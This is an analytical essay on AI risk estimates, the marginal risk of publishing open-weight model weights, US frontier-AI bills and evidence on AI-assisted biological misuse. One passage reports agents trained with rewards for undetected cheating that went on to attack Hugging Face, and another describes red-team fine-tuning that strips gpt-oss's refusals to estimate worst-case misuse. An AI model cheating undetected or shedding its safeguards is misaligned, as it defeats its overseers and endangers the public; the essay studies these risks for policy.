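When someone states their beliefs as numbers, other people can also check whether those beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman does not mention the inconsistency, but it supports her case, since nobody could have found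 it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Hickman cites a Metaculus question to show that crowds can forecast unusual events. The question, opened in December 2021, was whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, though some commentators had predicted that it would not. The forecasters did well, but this is one example chosen after the event, and they could follow troop movements and statements week by week. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that there is little evidence of that kind about extinction.

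Hickman also proposes comparing people's records on near-term questions about AI, so that people who are repeatedly surprised by its progress lose some credibility. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of such milestones if the milestone is meaningful. They agreed with a 96 per cent forecast on Metaculus that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they think reveals little about AI's effects on work or safety. Records on better-chosen milestones would help identify who understands the pace of progress. They would be weaker evidence about control, since someone can predict every new capability correctly and still be wrong about whether people can control very capable systems.

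Another reply is that some decisions require only a rough estimate. A safety test that delays a model by a week is probably worth running whether the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent. A permanent ban on open-weight models could be justified at 20 per cent but not at 0.1, depending on how much of the risk the ban would remove. The estimates of the two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk differed by about that much. Estimates can therefore support minor precautions that make sense across the whole range, but they are least useful for burdensome measures whose value depends on which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. The commenter would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

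### Studying the routes to disaster instead

A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal proposes setting P(doom) aside and examining how a catastrophe would come about. Its two authors have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental apocalypse, and they say supposedly new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones. They think people could do terrible damage with AI, but they do not believe it is about to act on motives of its own.

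They apply the method to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's training had rewarded its agents for cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then deliberately switched off its usual safeguards and gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets in a poorly secured test environment. Unlike a P(doom) of 10 per cent, a description like this identifies things that a company or a regulator can change. The authors also object to treating extinction as the standard for AI safety. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

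A government that studies the routes still needs probabilities, because it has limited money and must decide which route deserves most attention. The method can also miss routes nobody has thought of. Part of the essay's reassurance applies poorly to open weights. The essay finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (AI acting against its makers' intentions) in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. But people who download a model can remove its safeguards, so evidence about protected models does not show how the altered copies will behave.

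### Rules that do not start from P(doom)

Governments and companies can also act on what a particular model can do, without first agreeing on the chance of extinction. Under a capability threshold, a developer must add protections or hold back the weights once tests show that the model can perform a dangerous task, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen. Someone still has to decide which tasks are dangerous enough and how far to trust the tests, but evaluators can repeat a test if they dispute its result, which they can't do with a forecast for 2100.

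Several US proposals would require testing before release. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy before marketing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed requiring developers to meet federal standards and pass independent audits before releasing covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Özcan and colleagues report that a voluntary European Union code from July 2025 recommends that developers of open-weight models concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring a model afterwards is difficult.

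The alternative is to permit release while monitoring the risks. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended this in a July 2024 report required by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the weights of the models then available or to rule out restrictions on future ones. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and to keep the ability to act if the risks grew. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, and the report is now mainly of historical interest.

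Waiting for evidence works less well for published weights than for most products, even though such unreliable forecasts make it appealing. If evidence of danger arrives after a release, the government can restrict only later models. Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, evaluators can find some dangers before weights with similar capabilities are published, if the leading developers give them access to their best systems.

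Özcan and colleagues proposed a tiered system in July 2025. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would give the weights only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank vets scientists before they can use its medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they wouldn't hold the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. Developers would need to show that a release was safe, and the government institutes that test AI would lead in setting the thresholds.

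The case for common thresholds comes from how companies behaved without them. Anthropic judged in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might give dangerous help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated in May 2025, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks do not measure the dangers Anthropic had tested for. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous, but nobody could tell without a shared test.

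Thresholds also depend on specialists who may disagree. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND. Both concluded that the AI of the time could not create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. The National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and found little immediate cause for alarm, while RAND examined general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance in biology. A regulator who had read only one report might set a quite different threshold from one who had read only the other. The tier for credentialed researchers is also vulnerable to leaks, because a single leak would make the weights as irretrievable as if the developer had published them.

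### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most detailed attempt to write such rules into US law. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place more duties on larger developers, with size measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents |
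| Large frontier | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent organisation to assess whether its protections are adequate |

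The bill does not require anyone to estimate P(doom). It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons, crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. Many people who think extinction is very unlikely expect harm on roughly that scale, including the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel.

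Assessments of the largest developers still use probabilities. Their protections count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the "probability and magnitude" of both. This judgement is narrower than P(doom) because it concerns one model and dangers that someone can describe. It will still be a matter of opinion where there is no record of similar incidents, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies, though less strongly.

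The bill does not exempt open-weight models. A developer that first offers a model as a closed service and later publishes its weights may have to report on the model's risks again, because the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. After an unfavourable assessment, the assessors would recommend corrections, but publication would not automatically stop. If they saw an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

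The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. An order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and had no connection to the developer could apparently go on using them, so for open-weight models the emergency power would be useful mainly before publication.

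The computing threshold is a larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that training the open-weight Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the computing power that would bring a model under the bill. Developers are also learning to get more capability from the same computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time, but the bill would allow officials only to raise it.

The bill is also unclear about help that people can already get from other AI models. Assistance with weapons counts only if it is "not publicly available", which might exclude anything an existing open-weight model can provide. But a separate exemption for public information covers only information from sources other than AI models of this general kind. A regulator could cite that exemption against a developer who argued from the first clause that its release added nothing new.

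The AI Kill Switch Act, which other House members introduced in the same week, fits open weights even less well. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, but a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. The bill would cover systems offered to others only if the operator had earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, so it would miss many models that people can download for free.

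Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The original text would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

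## How a probability bears on a decision to release

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to compare the risk of catastrophe if it publishes them with the risk if it does not. Most of what could go wrong with AI could go wrong in either case. A person's P(doom) is in effect an average of the two risks, weighted by how likely the person thinks release is, so it does not show how much release would change the risk.

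### The inequality

On an expected-value view, people judge a choice by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Release is then worthwhile if

benefits of release > loss from catastrophe × (risk with release − risk without release)

Release is worthwhile if its benefits, net of any smaller harms, exceed the marginal risk multiplied by the loss from an existential catastrophe. The marginal risk is the probability of catastrophe with release minus the probability without it. Overall P(doom) does not enter the comparison. Suppose one person thinks release would raise the risk from 1 to 1.1 per cent, and another thinks it would raise it from 50 to 50.1 per cent. Both see a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points, so they should make the same decision if they put the same value on the benefits and the loss. If release lowers the risk, it is worthwhile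 even if it brings no other benefit.

The larger the possible loss, the more precise an estimate has to be. A government might value each life at $10 million and expect $10 billion of benefits from releasing a model. An attack that killed a million people would then be a loss of $10 trillion, so release would be worthwhile as long as it raised the probability of the attack by less than 0.1 percentage points. For human extinction, counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the limit would be about one in 8 million. Nobody can estimate a change that small. Arguments about extinction and open weights therefore tend to be about whether release raises or lowers the risk at all, while for smaller catastrophes people can sensibly weigh some added risk against the benefits.

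### Three invented forecasters

P(doom) does enter the decision if release changes each risk in proportion to its size. The marginal risk is then a sum over the routes to catastrophe:

marginal risk = (baseline risk of route 1 × proportional change) + (baseline risk of route 2 × proportional change) + …

The numbers in this example are invented. Three people, A, B and C, consider two routes to existential catastrophe, misuse and loss of control, and assume for simplicity that the two cannot both happen. A and B both think release would raise the risk of misuse by half, because more people could attempt an attack, and cut the risk of loss of control by a tenth, because more researchers could study how to prevent it. C has the same baseline estimates as A but thinks release would raise the risk of loss of control by a tenth.

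| Person | Misuse, without and with release | Loss of control, without and with release | Total, without and with release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% → 3% | 18% → 16.2% | 20% → 19.2% | −0.8 points |
| B | 2% → 3% | 0.5% → 0.45% | 2.5% → 3.45% | +0.95 points |
| C | 2% → 3% | 18% → 19.8% | 20% → 22.8% | +2.8 points |

A's P(doom) is eight times B's, yet A has reason to favour release and B has reason to oppose it. They agree about how release affects each risk. On their assumptions, anyone who thinks loss of control is more than five times as likely as misuse should conclude that release lowers the total risk. A and C have the same P(doom) but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether one effect of release raises or lowers risk. Nobody could predict the three positions from a survey that asked only for P(doom).

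The assumption that release changes risk in proportion to the baseline does not always hold. If published weights let ten more groups attempt an engineered epidemic, and each has the same small chance of success, release adds the same amount of risk whatever someone believes about rogue AI. People's estimates of the baseline and of the proportional change are probably also linked. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 99 per cent is unlikely to think that giving outside researchers access to weights would reduce that risk by a tenth.

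### Decisions for which overall P(doom) matters

For some decisions, P(doom) is close to the marginal risk because one of the options would remove the danger. The clearest case is the decision whether to build AI that could take over. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction an imaginary planner acting for everyone's benefit would accept in return for faster economic growth. In their main example, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year if AI does not take over, and by 30 per cent if it does and shares human goals. If it takes over and does not share them, everyone dies at once.

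The planner's answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula in which a parameter, θ, sets this rate. At their preferred value of 1.5, there is a ceiling on how good life can become, so even explosive growth adds little. The planner, who discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, would therefore accept the gamble only if the risk of extinction were below 0.28 per cent.

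Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk if people were going to build the AI anyway. They set θ to 1 for this calculation, which removes the ceiling and makes the gamble more attractive. The planner would give up 87.5 per cent of the world's consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, and about 25 per cent to remove two risks of 1 per cent, one immediate and one fifty years later. A higher P(doom) thus justifies a larger total effort on safety, and they conclude that the world spends far too little on it.

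The 0.28 per cent limit depends heavily on how far present consumption exceeds the level at which Growiec and Prettner treat life as no better than death. Their published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. If it were 50 times that level, with everything else unchanged, their formulas would give a limit of about 9 per cent. The price for removing a 10 per cent risk would fall only to about 75 per cent of consumption, so the case for spending heavily on a large risk depends much less on this ratio.

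These prices are for removing a risk completely, which no research programme is certain to do. For any real programme, the planner would again have to estimate how much it changes the risk. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of loss of control by a hundredth of its size. It would remove 0.18 percentage points for A and 0.005 for B, so A should be willing to pay 36 times as much. P(doom) is a better guide to safety budgets than to release because few people doubt that good safety research lowers the risk, whereas A and C disagree about whether release would raise or lower it.

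### Whether an equivalent model would be public anyway

C's figure of 2.8 points applies only if nobody else would publish a similar model when this developer withholds its weights. Suppose C thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that someone else would publish one at about the same time. The developer's release then adds only a quarter of 2.8 points, or 0.7, because in the other three-quarters of cases the extra risk would arise anyway. C should expect a total risk of 22.1 per cent without this release and 22.8 per cent with it.

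Developers can partly check such claims. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on questions about practical laboratory work with biological agents. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, scored about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026). The similar scores suggest that the release added little on that measure, though one test cannot show that two models are equally useful for everything an attacker might want.

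The availability of equivalent models reduces the benefits of a release as well as its marginal risk. If users could soon download such a model from another company, they would get most of the benefits anyway. When the benefits and the marginal risk both fall to a quarter of their original size, whichever was larger is still larger. The argument that "someone else will publish it" therefore favours release only if the people who would do harm are better at finding substitutes than the people who would benefit.

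*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how much release gives to groups that might otherwise find a substitute for the withheld model. State agencies and well-funded criminals can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, train a copy on a closed model's answers or use a foreign model, while defenders such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software usually cannot. If a group finds substitutes at an average rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and release gives it that fraction of the model's usefulness. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After one year, release therefore gives adversaries 39 per cent of the model's usefulness and defenders 50 per cent.

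Ordinary criminals pose a difficulty for this argument because they have almost no way to get a substitute, so a release gives them nearly all of the model's usefulness. Whether publishing the weights does more good than harm then depends on how dangerous these people are with the model and how much protection defenders build with it. Commey's rates are assumptions, and when Commey varied them along with the other inputs, each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, came out best in some cases. The calculation is most useful for identifying what a developer would have to find out about each group.

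A prediction that others will publish can also be self-fulfilling. If three developers each expect the others to release an equivalent model, each can call its own marginal risk small, and all three may publish. A government that could restrict all of them would be deciding about the whole 2.8 points. For a government that controls only some of them, the risk at stake lies between a single developer's marginal risk and the full 2.8 points. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the scientific evidence, notes that Chinese companies have become particularly important providers of open-weight models, so American rules alone would leave much of C's 75 per cent in place.

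### The marginal risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing how much open-weight models add to a particular kind of misuse, and applies them to two cases. This is a way to judge releases without an estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor worked on it with a large group of researchers before they published their case against using such estimates in policy.

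| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use photo editors and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
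| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is widespread |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known success by attackers using open models | Users retrain open models to depict specific people, and real victims have suffered |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | The models run on a laptop, so it is easier to act against specially adapted versions and the images themselves |
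| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them | Models already in circulation will stay there |
| Marginal risk, early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The first verdict is out of date. AI systems have since become far better at finding and exploiting flaws, and AI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The procedure remains more useful than its results because an evaluator can repeat each step as models and defences change. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and judged all but one incomplete. Several studies described something a model could help with but did not compare that help with what criminals could already do. Kapoor and colleagues add that these studies might still be right about the danger.

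In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers risk. The answer depends on what the release is compared with. A model that explains laboratory methods may add considerable risk compared with a web search. Compared with offering the same model through the developer's own service, publishing the weights adds only the risk from what people can do without the developer's filters and monitoring. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that such filters work.

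The choice of comparison also matters when there are many releases. If each developer compares its new model with those already public, every release raises the starting point for the next. Ten releases that each add 0.3 points would together add 3 points, though nobody had approved an increase of that size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this problem. A regulator could deal with it by also comparing each new model with the models that were public on a fixed date.

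The six steps cover only part of the inequality. Kapoor and colleagues deal only with known kinds of misuse, set AI takeover aside as speculative, and offer no way to weigh the marginal risk against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of withholding a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk more than offering a closed model does. In the invented example, this would mean setting the change in loss of control to zero, so A, B and C would all expect release to add one point. That assumption is defensible, but it removes the disagreement that separates A from C. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so the company has helped to write standards for its own releases.

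### The value of waiting

Because a developer can publish weights later but cannot recall them, waiting can be worthwhile even when immediate release has a positive expected value. A developer might see an 80 per cent chance that release would do $10 billion of net good and a 20 per cent chance that it would do $30 billion of net harm. The expected net good of releasing now is then $2 billion. If six months of tests would reveal which outcome to expect, and the delay reduced the good by $1 billion, the developer could publish only in the good case, and the expected net good would rise to $7.2 billion. Waiting would be better as long as the delay reduced the good by less than $7.5 billion.

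Nearly all of that gain comes from what the developer learns from the tests. If it learned nothing, it would face the same risk six months later for a smaller benefit. Waiting is also worth little if a competitor publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, or if the tests could not change the developer's decision.

A developer can widen access to a model in stages before releasing its weights. Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own service, and released the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Another reason to delay, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), is that a model too dangerous to release today may become safe to release once society is better protected.

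Giving defenders a head start works only if they are quick. In Commey's model, they must have protection running before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. With a private period of six months and Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries, defenders who need three months on average to put protection in place have a 74 per cent chance of finishing in time. If they need a year on average, the chance is 32 per cent, and extending the private period could not raise it above 51 per cent, because adversaries keep looking for substitutes.

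Withholding weights may also have permanent effects. Commey mentions political capture of the company that controls access and failures that affect every user of a central service at once. A person who fears that a few companies could use the delay to entrench their power would reject the claim that waiting keeps every option open.

### People who reject the calculation

Someone who accepts all of A's numbers might still refuse to publish. By those numbers, release would cut total risk by 0.8 points but raise the risk from misuse by one point. On an expected-value view, release is better because the resulting safety research would be expected to save more people than attackers would kill. Many people with rights-based views think it wrong to expose some people to a serious danger to protect a larger number of others. They may still disagree with each other about release, since the developer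 does not intend the attacks and the attackers are responsible for them. Rights can also support publication. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of a danger that reasonable people doubt.

Another alternative is a precautionary rule. Under one common version, people should avoid any action that might plausibly cause an irreversible disaster, even if they cannot estimate its probability. B and C can apply this rule easily because both think release adds to the danger. A thinks withholding the weights is more dangerous, so the rule gives A no clear answer unless A counts publishing as an action and withholding as inaction.

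Tse and colleagues would weigh risks against benefits for models of moderate risk but set a firm limit for the most dangerous ones. A developer would suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, such as a specified level of ability in cyberattacks or biological weapons, whatever its benefits. They would set lower limits for open weights than for closed models, and test what a well-equipped attacker could get out of an altered copy. Under such a rule, a developer may have to withhold a model even when equivalent ones are already public and its release would add almost no risk. Users would then lose the model's benefits, but a fixed limit prevents many small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed.

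## How release could change the risk of deliberate misuse

Publishing a model's weights affects misuse more directly than any other danger, because anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals and use it unobserved. The size of the effect depends on how much AI helps attackers and how much of that help is already available from closed models and older open-weight ones. Researchers have studied this most closely for biological attacks, where a single successful attack might kill millions.

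### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent. It also asked how this forecast would change under thirteen assumptions about what large language models (LLMs) could do. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the experts' median rose to 1.5 per cent. Some other capabilities raised it about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

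TIME reports that the participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025. Most thought AI would not reach the virologists' standard until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, in tests the institute ran with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates this troubleshooting test as much better evidence about real danger than two other common biology benchmarks, partly because it covers practical know-how missing from published information.

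TIME's headline that AI could make pandemics five times more likely overstates the forecasts. A forecaster who learns that AI has passed the test five years early may decide that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they thought, and leave their risk estimate unchanged. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute surveyed another panel, of 77 people, after o3's result. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is rough because different people answered, but it shows no sign of a fivefold rise.

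The 2025 study's questions on safeguards are the part most relevant to decisions about releasing weights. When the institute asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25 per cent a year. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they assumed two further measures were both in place: governments required frontier models to be closed and protected against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and major economies required companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

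The institute's summary gives a single figure, 0.4 per cent, for the whole package, so it is not an estimate of what closed weights achieve. The list of key findings mentions only the jailbreak protection and the screening. Depending on how much screening achieves by itself, the requirements on models could account for anything from almost none of the fall of 0.85 percentage points to all of it. The effects of closed weights and jailbreak protection would be hard to separate in any case, because the protection does little once anyone can retrain the model.

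The upper end of that range applies to a rule for all frontier models, in a world where AI has already made half the public competent at making viruses, so even that figure would not be the marginal risk of one release.

### What an attacker could make of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with machine learning skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model further but not build one like it from scratch. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests reduced its refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser, because browsing had substantially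 improved earlier models' results on such tests.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which stood in for what people might get out of a closed model by jailbreaking it. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Because other open-weight models already came close to the unaltered gpt-oss on most of the tests, OpenAI concluded that the release would add little, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

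OpenAI was judging its own product in this comparison. It did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But it used a version of o3 without refusals as its closed model, which assumes that a determined attacker can get past a closed model's safeguards. Publishing gpt-oss would have added more risk compared with a closed model whose safeguards held.

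Wallace and colleagues counted o3 as below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Yet o3 had matched the top virologists, a result that the institute's experts had linked to a fivefold rise in risk. An attacker with gpt-oss could reach roughly o3's level. Whether the release was safe therefore depends less on the scores, which nobody disputes, than on how much a model with such scores raises the risk of an epidemic.

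For cyberattacks, the team trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises and tested it on small simulated networks. It remained less capable than o3, which OpenAI then considered well below the danger level. Both models are now far behind the best models, so the result is less reassuring than it was, though the method can still be used.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Further training easily removes refusals because the model still contains the information it was trained to withhold. Developers can instead filter the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker would have to train the model on it. OpenAI partly did this for gpt-oss, removing hazardous biosecurity content and cutting several biology datasets by about half.

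Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, which suggests that cutting the data had little effect. They see some consolation in this, since an attacker may also gain little by training the model on more biology.

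This was a test of a mild filter. A stricter one might do better, but would make the model somewhat less useful to biologists for ordinary research. The loss would probably be smallest for small models, which people use mainly for narrower work such as coding. No filter can stop a model with a web browser from looking up what its developer left out. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents that write code may also be able to use, modify or even create specialised biological models. An agent could do that even if its training data contained little virology. GovAI recommends that developers of powerful biological models verify who their users are, and that governments protect the most sensitive pathogen data.

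### Novices in a laboratory

Written tests may be a poor guide to whether a beginner could do the physical work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research up to that December, judged the existing studies immature, often speculative and limited in their methods. Brent and McKelvey (2025) took the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND. Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the skills usually learned through laboratory practice.

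Active Site, a non-profit, tested this in a randomised trial whose results appeared in February 2026. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory with the necessary materials but minimal instructions. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from summer 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks modelled on reconstructing a virus. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known.

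| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, but it was slightly lower with them. These percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. With so few successes, the trial also can't rule out a moderate benefit. When Active Site pooled the results from all the tasks, its best estimate was that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. It does not show what newer models can do, or how much they would help someone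 with laboratory experience.

In a 2026 study by Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers, novices with language models outperformed trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants met no meaningful barrier from the models' safeguards. Publishing weights adds less risk if closed models readily give the same help. The marginal risk of release therefore grows as companies improve the safeguards on their closed models, even if the open-weight model stays the same.

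Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial and answered again. The median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, though nearly half left their number unchanged and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.7 per cent if a quarter of the people with language models succeeded, against 5 per cent of the others, and 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded.

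The last figure is very close to the 1.25 per cent from the 2025 study, in which experts had to assume that half of non-experts could make influenza. The tasks differ, but the two panels seem to agree fairly well about how dangerous widespread laboratory skill would be. It is less clear how soon AI will provide that skill. The second panel expected only 7 per cent of novices with language models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Forecasters had overestimated how well novices would do in this trial, but the first panel had expected AI's result on the virology test about five years later than it came.

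### From capabilities to expected deaths

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses this kind of test result to estimate deaths. He considers attacks by individuals or very small groups, and multiplies estimates of how many people could attempt one, how many would, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. In his main scenario, an AI system enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning. Without new safeguards, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI could also help to discover new viruses, expected deaths would reach about 50,000 a year.

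Righetti's estimate of 14,000 has a 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and gave a median of 8,000. They had first read a draft with his reasoning, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. These figures estimate the effect of the capability itself, so they measure the effect of publishing weights only if closed models would give attackers no help.

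In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many more people would die if developers published the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, compared with a world where such models exist only behind good safeguards. His estimate was about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty.

Most of Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths comes from a small chance of a very large pandemic. He puts the deaths from Covid-19 at around 30 million and thinks open weights would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much worse than Covid-19. One reason he gives to expect a long tail is that a widely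 reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have. His estimate is several times Righetti's additional 12,000 deaths but is well within Righetti's range.

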